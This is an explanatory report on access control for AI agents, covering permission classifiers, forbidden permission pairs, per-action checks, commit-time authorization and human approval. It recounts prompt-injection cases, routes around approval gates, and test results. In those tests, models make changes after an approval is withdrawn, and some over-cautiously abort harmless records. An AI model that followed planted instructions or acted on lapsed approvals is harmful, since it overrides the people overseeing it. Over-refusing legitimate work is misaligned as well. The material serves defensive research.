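The score for removed exposure goes up even when the system withholds a permission the task needs, so a system that refuses everything gets a perfect score. The score therefore means little without the rate of wrongful denials, which Noyan measures as the share of tasks denied at least one permission they need.

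### What the classifier achieved

Noyan trained the classifier on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100. The role ceiling alone removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%.

The classifier alone removed 84.2% of permissions. Adding the ceiling raised this by only 0.2 points, all from two tasks in which it mistakenly removed a permission the task needed. The ceiling therefore didn't help with these ordinary requests, though it would matter more if someone fooled the classifier.

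Comparing against an agent that holds all 15 permissions exaggerates the classifier's benefit, because few companies would let a finance agent propose changes to their code. A fairer baseline is an agent with its department's full role. Against that baseline, the classifier still cut exposure by 78.3%.

A perfect system could not have removed much more than 84.4% of the permission weight. The classifier alone left an average weight of 4.89 per task, of which only 0.53 was excess. The tasks therefore needed an average weight of at least 4.36, so no system could have removed more than about 86% without denying permissions they needed. The classifier's main weakness was that it denied some of those needed permissions.

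Noyan's classifier is a version of RoBERTa-large, an older, openly available model with 355 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Training it for this task took about 14 minutes on one graphics chip. Noyan compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model from Anthropic, which received instructions and six examples instead of special training.

| Measure | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
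|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.881 | 0.886 |
| Average weighted excess | 0.63 | 1.12 |
| Tasks with any excess permission | 23% | 42% |
| Tasks denied something they needed | 21% | 11% |

F1 combines the share of granted permissions that tasks needed with the share of needed permissions that the system granted, and a perfect score is 1. The two models' F1 scores are nearly equal on a test of 100 tasks, but RoBERTa-large grants fewer unneeded permissions that an attacker could exploit and blocks more tasks than Haiku by denying permissions they need. This comparison used slightly looser thresholds than the 84.4% result, but RoBERTa-large denied at least one needed permission in 21% of tasks at both settings.

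A small classifier is attractive to a hospital because it can run on the hospital's own computers, so requests containing patients' details never leave the building. The hospital could also retrain it cheaply when its policy changes.

### A standard the system did not meet

Before the experiment, Noyan set a standard for using the system in a real company. It had to wrongly deny a permission in fewer than 10% of tasks, and at least 90% of the permissions it granted, averaged across the 15 types, had to be necessary for the task. No setting of either model met both conditions. With the role ceiling added, RoBERTa-large's denial rate rose to 23%. Haiku came closest on denials, with a rate of exactly 10% at its loosest setting, but only about 70% of the permissions it granted at that setting were necessary.

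The result is unlikely to be due to chance, because with 100 test tasks, a measured rate of 21% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 14% to 30%, all above the limit. Noyan estimated that a fixed list of approved recipients for outside email would reduce the rate to 18%. The other errors were spread over so many permissions that no similar shortcut would fix them.

In a clinic that gave its agents 200 tasks a day, a 21% denial rate would leave 42 tasks without a permission they needed. If each one took staff three minutes to sort out, the work would take just over two hours a day. The greater danger is a denial that nobody notices, as with the lithium missing from the medicines list. The clinic's actual rate could be higher or lower, because Noyan's requests came from a fictional software company, so the clinic would need to measure it before letting such a system block anything.

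Noyan suggests an observe-only mode, in which the agent keeps its full role and the system records each action it would have refused. Staff can then check how many of those refusals would have been mistakes. However, the agent has the same standing access as before until the clinic starts enforcing the decisions.

### Permissions that are still too broad

Noyan blames the remaining excess mostly on the list of permissions. Database access alone accounts for 34% of the weighted excess, and Noyan proposes splitting that permission by data sensitivity. This might reduce the excess, but it could also increase wrongful denials, because the classifier would have more permissions to get right.

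Coarse permissions also make the 84.4% look better than it is. If a task needs one database table, the system counts database access as necessary and records no excess, even though the agent can read every other table. In a hospital, permission to read patient records would count as justified for a task about one patient. To limit access to that patient's records, the hospital would have to add the patient's number to the token, as in the MRI example.

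In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a test that does detect this kind of excess. In one of its tasks, an agent has to read a landlord's notice and update a rent payment. An instruction hidden in the notice tells the agent to redirect a different payment to an attacker. Both changes use the same tool, so a permission for that tool allows both. At each stage of a task, Ajar checks whether a security system would allow calls like these, including calls the agent never tried to make. It weights an irreversible payment 27 times as heavily as a harmless read.

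The researchers ran Ajar on five security systems. Two of them allowed almost the same amount of excess permission, but the slightly stricter one completed 37 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks. A high rate of wrongful denials therefore isn't simply a result of tight permissions, and a better design may reduce both wrongful denials and excess permission.

### What the forbidden combinations added

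The third layer targets what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read a planted instruction, collect private data and send it to the attacker. Noyan wrote three rules, each of which removes a permission when a risky pair occurs together:

- Reading the database and contacting web addresses
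- Reading the database and sending email outside the company
- Reading an uploaded file and contacting web addresses

Some departments are exempt from the first two because the pair is part of their work. Finance, for example, may both query the database and write to outside auditors.

The rules did not raise the 84.4% figure, because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. Without the exemptions, the rules changed the permissions for seven tasks, and in six of those they removed a permission the task needed.

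Noyan then considered a case in which an attacker had bypassed the classifier, leaving the agent with its department's whole role. The rules removed between 11.5% and 13.6% of the weighted exposure in three departments and none in the other three. They also blocked 6% of legitimate tasks in Engineering, 22% in Security and 31% in Data and Analytics. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not need both permissions in the pair and failed because the department's role included both.

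Noyan proposes to fix this by applying the rules while the agent works. The agent could use either permission, and the system would block it only if it then tried to use the other. This should avoid nearly all of those failures, but Noyan has not tested it.

Any such rule would work badly for Dr Osei's MRI agent, because the agent's job can involve all three parts of the trifecta. The rule would either stop the agent from doing that job or have to exempt it, which would leave the danger in place. The two separate tokens and the doctor's approval in the MRI example suit this case better.

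### When the task description is misleading

The classifier reads ordinary text, so anyone who can influence that text can influence the permissions. Suppose a receptionist pastes a patient's email into a request and asks the agent to book the appointment it mentions. The email also says that the booking requires a search of all patient records and a message to an outside address. The classifier may treat this as part of the task and grant both permissions. The agent may then use those permissions to follow the same planted instruction.

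Surapani and colleagues also warn that a manipulated prompt can widen the permissions derived from it. In Noyan's system, an attacker could at worst gain every permission within the role ceiling except the forbidden combinations. This limit is the best argument for keeping both the ceiling and the ban on those combinations. How often such an attack would succeed is unknown, because all 600 requests were legitimate.

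An honest description can mislead the classifier too. In Noyan's example, an agent investigating an alert seems at first to need only the ticket, but the ticket leads it to the source code, which the agent must then run to reproduce the fault. The classifier reads only the original request, so the system must either interrupt the work or grant more permissions at the start than the request seems to justify.

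*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the permissions a task needs also depend on how the agent does it. An agent asked for a report on a clinic's waiting times might use a table of monthly totals or open every patient's appointments. The second plan may need all of its permissions, but the first would produce an adequate report with far less access. A system should therefore compare possible plans before deciding which permissions the task requires.

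### Checking each action during the task

One alternative is to tell the agent what it may do and rely on it to comply. *SudoBench* (2026) tested ten models on pairs of requests, one authorised and one not. Without information about authorisation, the models handled both requests correctly in only 5.8% of pairs. In one group of tests, where each instruction was labelled with its source, they refused 91% of the unauthorised requests but carried out only 58% of the authorised ones. Wrongful denial is evidently a problem for large models as well as small classifiers.

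Other researchers keep the decision outside the agent but check every action as it happens. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) describe Conseca, a system they developed at Google. Conseca writes one policy per request and checks each action against it, although Noyan says it writes a new policy for each action.

For a request to answer urgent work emails, Conseca's policy let the agent send messages only from the user's account, only to colleagues and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It did not let the agent delete anything. The model that writes the policy receives the request and information the developer trusts, such as email addresses and file names, but not the contents of emails, which protects it from instructions hidden in them. An ordinary program then checks the agent's actions against the policy.

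With Conseca, an agent completed an average of 12.0 out of 20 tasks, compared with 14.0 without restrictions and none under a fixed policy that banned all changes. Conseca also stopped the agent from obeying a planted email that asked it to forward security reports, except when the user had told it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. That exception is a limitation of writing the policy in advance, because a request to follow instructions found elsewhere doesn't specify what they are.

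*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PAuth, a system that checks the exact details of each action. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from their Chase account. Chase's server uses a language model to translate the request into simple code, and a conventional program turns the code into a rule that the payment must go to Citi and equal the balance divided by four. Citi signs the balance so that the agent cannot alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 but asks the user about one of $101.

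PAuth blocked all 634 unauthorised actions in its test and allowed all 100 legitimate tasks, but only after the researchers rewrote the vague requests. For example, a request to update the rent had to state the new amount. With the original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without a question to the user. PAuth therefore depends partly on the person writing the request to be specific.

PAuth suits payments better than clinical documents. It treats anything a language model writes as unpredictable, so it would require approval whenever an agent sent a letter the agent had written. Each server also has to read the whole request, so an insurer could see whatever the doctor had told the agent.

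*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) adjusts which tools the agent can use at every step. It normally treats read-only tools as low-risk and tools that change something as high-risk. While the agent is reading, it has all the low-risk tools and no others. When the agent proposes a change, it gets only the tools for that change, and a separate language model decides whether the change fits the task so far.

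On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, AgenTRIM reduced successful prompt injections, and the agent completed more tasks than it did without protection. With AgenTRIM, the agent took about 1.85 times as long and cost about twice as much to run. The default risk classification would be a poor choice for a hospital, where reading the wrong record is already a privacy breach. Organisations can change it, so a hospital could classify reading patient records as high-risk, but this would require more checks.

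The tests used different tasks and measures, so the results in the table do not rank the systems.

| System | When it decides | Legitimate tasks | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noyan's three layers | Once, before the task | 77 of 100 had every permission they needed | Not tested |
| Conseca | One policy per request, then a check on each action | 12.0 of 20 completed, against 14.0 without restrictions | Blocked one planted email where forwarding was inappropriate |
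| PAuth | One set of rules per request, then a check on each action | 71 of 100 ran without a question as first worded; 100 of 100 after rewriting | Blocked 634 of 634 unauthorised actions |
| AgenTRIM | At each step | More completed than without protection | Reduced successful attacks |

### When harmless permissions combine

All four systems can miss harm that builds up from individually acceptable actions. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that flooding someone's inbox is harmful even though sending one email is not, and that Conseca checks each email without considering earlier ones.

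Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that least privilege is insufficient for agents because they can combine their permissions with those of other agents. An agent that cannot open a sensitive record may still be able to approve someone else's access to it. Parisel therefore wants organisations to examine what an agent could do through every other agent it can influence.

Suppose a hospital's ward agent reads and updates psychiatric notes and adds patients to a shared discharge list. A transport agent reads that list and the hospital's vehicle bookings, and emails a taxi company. Each agent has only the permissions its job requires. But if the ward agent copies a diagnosis onto the list, because of a hidden instruction or a careless summary, the transport agent may send that diagnosis to the taxi company. Noyan's forbidden combinations would not prevent this, because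 they apply only to one agent's permissions for one task.

Parisel's method would look for such a connection before anything went wrong. It arranges the organisation's systems in a tree, with the whole hospital at depth 0, its departments at depth 1 and so on. The distance between two systems is

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

Here D is the depth of the smallest part of the organisation that contains both systems, and F is a number from 1 to 2 that increases with the systems' sensitivity. If F is 2, two systems in the same department are 0.25 apart, and two in different departments are 1 apart.

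The method draws an arrow from one agent to another if the two can exchange messages. It also draws an arrow if the first can write something the second can read, provided that the greatest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. For example, the ward agent can write psychiatric notes and the transport agent can read vehicle bookings, which belong to another department, so the distance is 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the method draws the arrow. Staff can then follow the arrows from any agent to find everything it might affect.

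Parisel offers a theory and an invented example but no experiment, so nobody knows how many dangerous combinations the method would find or how many false alarms it would raise. An arrow means only that influence is possible. In a hospital where most agents read and write the same patient records, a low threshold might connect nearly all the agents, and staff would learn little from the result.

The ward and transport agents need a simpler repair. The hospital could replace the free text on the discharge list with fixed fields for the patient's name, the pick-up time and whether they use a wheelchair, so the ward agent would have nowhere to enter a diagnosis.

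## Checking that an approval still holds when the action takes effect

Narrow permissions limit what an agent may do, but they don't keep an approval up to date. Suppose Mr Haddad approves the water plant's night-time pressure cut at 22:00, and at 00:50 firefighters start drawing water from hydrants in the district. The proposal is still within the engineers' limits and the grant has not expired. At 01:00 the gateway lowers the pressure, because its program doesn't check whether hydrants are in use.

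Here, the facts behind the approval changed. In other cases, somebody withdraws the approval before the action happens, or the action differs from the one the person approved. Programmers call a change between the approval and the action a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Schneier on Security's *Time-of-Check Time-of-Use Attacks Against LLMs* (2025) quotes research on the version that affects agents, in which a file or reply changes after an agent validates it but before the agent uses it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) summarises a similar failure described by the security organisation OWASP. A procurement agent gets permission for a purchase, the user's spending limit is then cut, and the agent buys anyway under the old permission.

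Agents widen the gap between approving an action and taking it. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guarded Commits* that the person who approved a change to a company's code used to hold the login that made the change, which tied the approval to the action. With an agent, the person reviews the change on one screen while the agent holds the credential somewhere else, so the agent can act on an old approval or without one.

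### Seventeen fixed flaws

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories, which are public notices of flaws that a vendor has fixed. Thirteen concern OpenClaw, the program behind the gym booking. The other four concern the coding agents Cursor and Claude Code, two each.

In 12 of the 17, the product did something the approval didn't cover, even though nothing had changed between the approval and the action. In some cases, the approval screen left out part of the command. In others, the product applied permission for one folder or machine to another, or recorded an approval so loosely that it later covered different instructions. In the remaining five, the approval remained in force after something changed. For example, someone could rewrite a script after the user had approved it, or tighten a policy while an approved action waited in a queue.

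Fixing most of these flaws therefore required the product to compare the action with what the person had agreed to, not just recheck that the approval was still in force.

The 17 cases show that both kinds of failure occur in products people use. They don't measure how often agents fail, because one product accounts for most of them, and Santos-Grueiro chose the categories and left out four advisories as debatable. Two widely used toolkits also leave room for these failures. LangChain's approval feature and OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, both run an approved action without rereading the approval or the state of the outside system.

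### Five conditions at one moment

Santos-Grueiro's remedy is commit-time authorization, which requires five things to be true at the moment an action is committed. To commit an action is to make its effect lasting, for example by saving a new dose or sending an email. The right-hand column applies these conditions to an agent that asks a hospital's dispensing system to release a drug order.

| Condition | What must be true | Drug order |
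|---|---|---|
| Live grant | Someone entitled to approve this action has done so, and the approval is still in force | A pharmacist's approval to release the order |
| Current facts | The facts the approval relied on still hold | The order is still the version the pharmacist saw |
| Completed prior steps | Everything that had to happen first has happened | The allergy check has finished |
| Exact match | The request is the approved one, with the same target, operation and content | The request names this order and not another patient's |
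| Permitted route | The program or branch of work sending the request may still do so | Nobody has cancelled the agent's task |

A justification J is a bundle of claims about these conditions: g for the grant, P for the facts, O for the prior steps, b for the match and e for the route. Let c be the exact action and σ the true state of all the systems involved. Then

Valid(σ, c, J) = Shape(J) ∧ Trusted(J) ∧ Coherent(J) ∧ Live(g, c) ∧ Current(P) ∧ Ready(O) ∧ Bound(b, c) ∧ Eligible(e)

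The symbol ∧ means "and". The first three terms concern the bundle itself. Shape means that the bundle contains every claim the organisation's policy requires, Trusted means that each claim comes from a system entitled to make it, and Coherent means that all the claims belong to the same justification. The last five terms are the conditions in the table, judged against σ. Of these five, every policy must require a grant and an exact match, but it can leave out the other three where they don't apply.

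An agent may present several justifications, which form a set 𝒞. The system allows the action if at least one of them is valid:

∃ J ∈ 𝒞 such that Valid(σ, c, J)

If one pharmacist withdraws an approval and another pharmacist's approval of the same version is still in force, the order can go ahead.

### A change that nobody approved

Santos-Grueiro gives an example in which leaving out the Coherent term causes trouble. Someone gives approval 3 when a ticket, the record of one request in a customer support system, is at version 7. The ticket then changes to version 8. Approval 4 covers version 8, but its owner later revokes it, while approval 3 remains in force. An agent now asks to update the ticket.

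| Question | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it still in force? | Yes | No |
| Was it given for the current version? | No | Yes |

A program that checks the two conditions separately finds that each is met, because one approval is in force and another is for version 8. Both approvals are genuine, but neither meets both conditions, so no approval in force covers the ticket as it now stands. Separate checks can pass with a different justification for each condition, whereas commit-time authorization requires a single justification that passes on every condition.

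Suppose the ticket is a morphine order. Version 7 is for 5 mg, and a pharmacist approves it. The doctor then raises the dose to 10 mg, creating version 8. The pharmacist approves that too, but withdraws the second approval after a blood test shows kidney failure, which makes morphine's breakdown products build up. Nobody cancels the first approval. The agent asks only to "release this order", so the dispensing system takes the dose from the current version. With separate checks, it would release 10 mg, a dose no pharmacist currently approves.

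To prevent this, each system signs its claim together with the identifier of the justification it belongs to. The dispensing system can then detect that "in force" comes from approval 3 and "version 8" from approval 4, and reject the mismatched claims. The hospital could instead put the dose in the request, which would expose this mismatch, but it would also have to include the frequency, the route into the body and every other detail that matters.

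None of the 17 advisories involved a mixture like this, and Santos-Grueiro produced it only in constructed tests. It is a reason to design the check carefully, though it is not known to have caused harm.

### Checking and acting in one step

Even a complete check can be out of date a moment later. If the dispensing system confirms the approval at 14:00:00.0 and releases the drug at 14:00:00.2, the pharmacist can withdraw the approval in between.

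The receiving system closes that gap by making the check and the change one indivisible step, which databases have long been able to do. The system locks the relevant records, checks the justification, makes the change and releases the lock. A withdrawal therefore cannot take effect between the check and the change. If it takes effect before the step, the system refuses the request. If it takes effect afterwards, the drug was released under a valid approval.

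Santos-Grueiro built a checker called CommitGate that examines the justifications first and can refuse a request early if it cannot succeed. Its answer is provisional because the receiving system has to decide again when it makes the change. A system that does all the checks itself is just as safe without CommitGate. The main benefit of CommitGate is that each service doesn't have to write its own selection rules.

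This only works directly if the system that makes the change also controls the approvals. In many hospitals, pharmacy approvals might be in one system and orders in another, and a lock in one database cannot stop somebody from changing the other.

For that case, Santos-Grueiro uses a single-use reservation. The approval system checks the justification and issues a signed permit for one action. The permit contains the exact action, the record version, an expiry time and a unique number. The receiving system checks the permit and uses it up in the same step as the change, so nobody can reuse it.

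Santos-Grueiro tested five defences on ticket changes requested by language models, with approvals held by a separate service. Each defence was run 15 times in each of four situations, for a total of 300 runs. When the approval disappeared after an ordinary recheck of both systems, the change went through in all 15 runs. Using reservations instead prevented the change in all 15, because the approval service refused to issue the permit.

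A reservation narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Like a self-contained token, the permit works until it expires, even if the pharmacist withdraws the approval. If a permit lasts τ and each system's clock is within ε of the true time, the receiving system can use it up to τ + 2ε after issue. For a one-second permit and clocks accurate to a millisecond, that is 1.002 seconds. A hospital that cannot accept this delay needs permits it can revoke, or a way for both systems to commit together.

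Very short permits can expire before a change finishes. With sixteen workers on one desktop computer, no change finished within a 10-millisecond permit. Longer permits helped when the workers changed different records, but when all sixteen tried to change the same record, only one could succeed, because the first change created a new version of the record and made the other fifteen permits obsolete.

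### Do agents notice a withdrawn approval?

An agent that checks for itself whether an approval still holds might make some of these mechanisms unnecessary. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 invented office tasks that ended in a lasting change. The agent had explicit instructions to make the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The agent got either no signal, a factual notice, or a tool for checking the current status.

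The table counts the runs in which an agent with no outside check finished the task by making a change it was no longer authorized to make. There were two changes per task, which made 36 runs for each entry. Anthropic's safety filter blocked many of Claude Fable 5's requests, and the model's figures cover only the runs the filter let through.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
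| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

The first column is partly unfair to the models, because in most of the 36 runs they had no way to discover the change. In the other 14, they could have found it by rereading the record, but GPT-5.6 Sol still made the unauthorized change in 8 of those runs and Gemma in 13.

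Notices worked well for the three strongest models. They helped Qwen less, mostly because in 12 of its 15 failures it had sent the change together with the preparatory request, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped only the models that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet did so in 12.

A hospital should therefore send its agents notices, which take few resources to send and seem to prevent a lot of wasted work. It can't rely on notices alone, however much the model improves, because the pharmacist may withdraw an approval after the agent has taken its last step.

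Models can also be too cautious. In a separate test, they had to either commit or abort records that carried an explicit warning that their authorization was no longer valid. Qwen committed 207 of 215 such records. GPT-5.6 Sol committed only 4, but it also aborted all 54 harmless records that Santos-Grueiro included for comparison.

Ordinary benchmarks can miss these failures. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable permission to three customer service tasks from τ-bench, a standard test, and withdrew it just before the agent's first change. Four of the five models completed all three tasks without permission. The official scorer still gave them full marks because it checks only the final state of the database.

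### Tests with the check in place

In the most realistic test, an OpenHands agent had to fix two old bugs in a real software library, test the code and publish it to production. In some runs, the owner silently withdrew permission to publish after the agent had read the approval. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet made 12 such attempts with a publishing service that checked only whether the code was the expected version. All 12 went through, and the code passed its tests each time. When the service also checked the permission in the same step as publishing, none of the 12 attempts after a withdrawal went through, while all 12 with a valid permission did.

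After the refusals, the agents published to a separate trial environment in 11 cases and stopped in one. The instructions had named the trial environment as a fallback, and the agents had separate permission to use it. The two weaker models rarely got as far as publishing, so their runs provide little evidence about the check.

In the LangChain test, an approver accepted a pending change to a ticket after the ticket's owner had altered the ticket. LangChain showed the model the ticket when the model requested the change. After collecting the approval, LangChain executed the change without rereading the ticket, so the model had no chance to intervene. In 23 runs, LangChain alone made 28 unauthorized changes. In the matching runs with CommitGate and a protected ticket service, all 28 were refused.

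Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that the protected results hold by construction, since a system that enforces a rule blocks violations of it. The more useful findings are that existing software let the changes through and that the check didn't stop legitimate work. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) reports similar results for agents recovering from errors. A single check at the start rejected none of 112 scripted actions whose authority had lapsed, while a fresh check at each sensitive action rejected all 112. Recovery still succeeded in all 32 cases where the agent was entitled to continue.

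CommitGate added an average of 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the first check, compared with a simpler program that enforced the same policy. The whole sequence, including the reservation, took about 47 to 57 milliseconds. That is negligible for a drug order, but it would take up about half the time available to a controller that adjusts a valve ten times a second. This is another reason to have people approve the setpoint instead of each adjustment.

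### Ending a permission with the subtask

Commit-time authorization determines whether an action may go ahead, but it doesn't revoke permissions that an agent no longer needs. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) addresses this problem for coding agents, which may need a second file for only one step of a task but keep access to it until the task ends.

The system, called Portico, starts the agent with a few permissions and a written list of others it may request. When the agent requests one, Portico issues a temporary handle for the requested file and operation, then cancels it when the subtask ends. The agent may still remember the file's name but can no longer open the file.

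Portico also offers a way to tell when a task has finished, a question that Artis and the six security agencies left open. It accepts only events from sources it trusts, such as a passing test that Portico itself started or a signal from the software that manages the work. The agent's own statement that it has finished has no effect. A hospital could use the doctor's signature on a discharge letter to mark the end of a task.

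Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never cancelled them. In ten runs of each, agents tried to reread a file after the subtask had closed. Portico refused all ten times, and the other version allowed it all ten times. Portico also blocked all six scripted attempts to write with an old handle, while the other version blocked none.

Those results follow almost directly from the design, but agents also completed fewer tasks under Portico. In one set of coding tasks, they completed 161 of 185 runs under Portico, compared with 180 with a fixed list of permissions. On real software projects, they completed 31 of 42 under Portico and all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Some permissions closed too early, and some agents failed to ask for a new one. When agents could not request anything beyond their starting permissions,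 they completed only about a fifth of the first set. Somebody also has to write the list for each task in advance, and Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long that takes.

The two designs complement each other, because cancelling a handle may come too late if an action is already under way when a subtask closes. Portico's guarantee then depends on either rechecking the handle immediately before the action takes effect or processing the closure and the action strictly one after the other.

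### What the proofs establish

Santos-Grueiro also proved properties of commit-time authorization in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. First, the selection procedure returns only a whole, valid justification. Second, if every protected action goes through the receiving system, and that system checks and acts in one step, then every action it completes has a valid justification at that instant. This holds for any sequence of events, no matter when approvals are withdrawn or records change. Third, a reservation works only once, only for the action it names, and only within the time limit given above.

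The proofs also cover the morphine order. If the policy requires the version, every accepted justification contains an approval that is in force and was given for the current version. This holds only if the systems that issue claims issue only true ones and never reuse an identifier. If the approval system gave approvals 3 and 4 the same identifier, the mixture would be accepted.

These proofs are about a mathematical model. They assume that nobody can forge a signature and that the clocks are accurate enough, and they leave out crashes. They also don't show that the software matches the model. In the 300-run ticket test, for example, the version in the justification was the one the agent had seen, not one taken from the approval's record. The test ensured that the two were the same, but a hospital would have to take the version from the record.

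### Facts the policy leaves out

The proofs cannot show which facts an organisation should check. If the water plant's policy doesn't mention hydrants, the gateway will lower the pressure during the fire, and its justification will still be valid.

In *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, Shu (2026) took 10,302 actions that agents had proposed in a standard security test and changed the circumstances after approval, which made 4,403 of the actions invalid. A system that checked only at approval let all 4,403 through. Shu's system, which checked again when an action was about to take effect, stopped every one and allowed all 5,899 valid actions. But on 2,560 attacks that other researchers had written, it let 25% through. Most of those attacks depended on facts it didn't track, such as where a piece of data had come from.

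The attacks came from *CONTINUITY* (2026), which presents a rival system that stopped all of them. Because the same people designed the system and the attacks, this is weak evidence that it would do as well elsewhere. Shu also tested a reimplementation based on Santos-Grueiro's approach, which let 44.5% of the attacks through. Santos-Grueiro objects that the reimplementation used a different policy and receiving system. Either way, the results depended heavily on which facts each system checked.

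Tying an approval to every possible fact would block valid actions. Santos-Grueiro's LangChain policy tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket, so an edit to a field the agent hadn't read was enough to block an approved change. An early version of Shu's system refused valid actions because another program had regenerated an internal identifier, although nobody's permissions had changed. A hospital that tied a morphine approval to the whole chart would block the order whenever a nurse recorded a temperature. Tying the approval to the order, the allergies and the kidney results would be more sensible, but somebody with clinical knowledge has to draw up that list.

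### Routes around the check

The check protects only actions that pass through it. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six toolkits for building agents, five of which can pause for approval before an action. In all five, a second action in the same step could take effect while the first was waiting. A person who rejected the first action might believe that everything had stopped, even though the second had already sent an email.

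Khan then ran live models on unmodified toolkits and found the problem in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural customer service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the problem didn't arise. An outside gate blocked every violation in the tests, as long as all the agent's actions had to go through it.

One way to ensure this check happens is to give the credential only to the component that makes it. Bindschaedler and colleagues build their design around this rule. It records each approval in a permanent ledger, and the component acts only if the record matches the action, the policy and the steps the agent took. They warn that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically leave the user's credentials within the agent's reach. They tested their record-keeping on 271,035 past decisions but did not try the design in a working approval system.

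For the morphine order, the equivalent rule is that only the dispensing system can release the drug. If the agent also had a login to the database behind that system, it could mark the order as released without any check.

### What a late refusal cannot undo

Withdrawing an approval can't recall information the agent has already sent. If the agent has sent a patient's notes to an insurer, withdrawing the approval can only stop further messages. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* adds that revoking an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request the agent has already submitted, and only the service that received the request can cancel it.

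If an agent requests 5 mg of morphine and the connection fails before the reply arrives, it may not know whether the request went through. If it tries again, the patient may get a second dose. Services usually prevent this by giving each request an identifier and ignoring repeats. An agent can accidentally bypass this protection if, after a failure, it makes a new plan, splits the request in two or uses a different tool, because the service will then treat the order as new. Two sub-agents can also cause a double dose if each has permission to order one dose and the doctor wanted only one in total.

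The dispensing system should therefore keep a single count of the doses the approval allows, and reserve a dose in the same step as it checks the count. If the connection drops, the system should treat the reserved dose as possibly given until a nurse or the cabinet's own record confirms what happened.

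## How well human and third-party approval works

A dispensing system that checks each approval as it releases a drug can confirm that a pharmacist approved this exact dose, but not that the pharmacist read the request. After fifty-nine orders without a problem in one afternoon, a pharmacist may approve the sixtieth out of habit. The value of an approval depends on what the approver knows, what they want and how much attention they have left.

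### Six possible approvers

The person who set the task is usually the approver, because they are already there and know what they meant. Third-party approval brings in someone else.

| Approver | Relevant knowledge | Interest | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who set the task, such as Dr Osei | Which patient and which scan they meant | Getting the task done | Harm to other people; extra data in an attachment |
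| Owner of the data or equipment, such as a records manager | Who may use it and what else depends on it | Avoiding leaks and damage, with little to gain from speed | Clinical urgency; what the requester intended |
| Second employee, such as a pharmacist | The rules and habits of the profession | Preventing errors, but also keeping up with their own work | Facts that only the first person has |
| Patient | Their own wishes, history and allergies | Good care and privacy | Technical details; anything that happens while they are too ill to answer |
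| Outside organisation, such as an insurer | Its own rules and records | Its own costs and liability | Whatever the hospital leaves out |
| Another AI model | The text it receives | None of its own, though its maker may want few interruptions | A hidden instruction or mistake that also misled the agent |

The best approver depends on what could go wrong. Dr Osei is the right person to notice that the agent has picked the wrong patient. A records manager is more likely to object that the attachment contains ten years of notes when the insurer needs two, but neither of them would be much help in checking a morphine dose.

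In the gym case, the person who set the task stood to gain from an action that would harm a stranger. A hospital can't ask patients to approve every look at their charts, but it can ask them about decisions that depend on their wishes, such as sharing their notes with a drug trial. An insurer's approval settles whether the insurer will pay for the scan, and an insurer that saves money by refusing is a poor judge of whether the patient needs it.

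### What coding agents reveal about attention

Most of the evidence on approving individual actions comes from software developers. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users before running most commands or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%.

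People can approve most requests without being careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, which suggests they read some of what they are asked to approve, although someone may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach.

In an experiment that Anthropic describes in the same article, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and, partway through, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

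Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since even fairly fresh testers missed about five out of six. They worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and developers may be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic also had a reason to welcome the result, because it was replacing the requests with an automatic check. Still, developers would have to be far more careful than the testers to raise 13.6% to a rate that a hospital could rely on.

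Many users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. That can work for code, because a developer can usually restore an earlier version, but not for notes already sent to an insurer.

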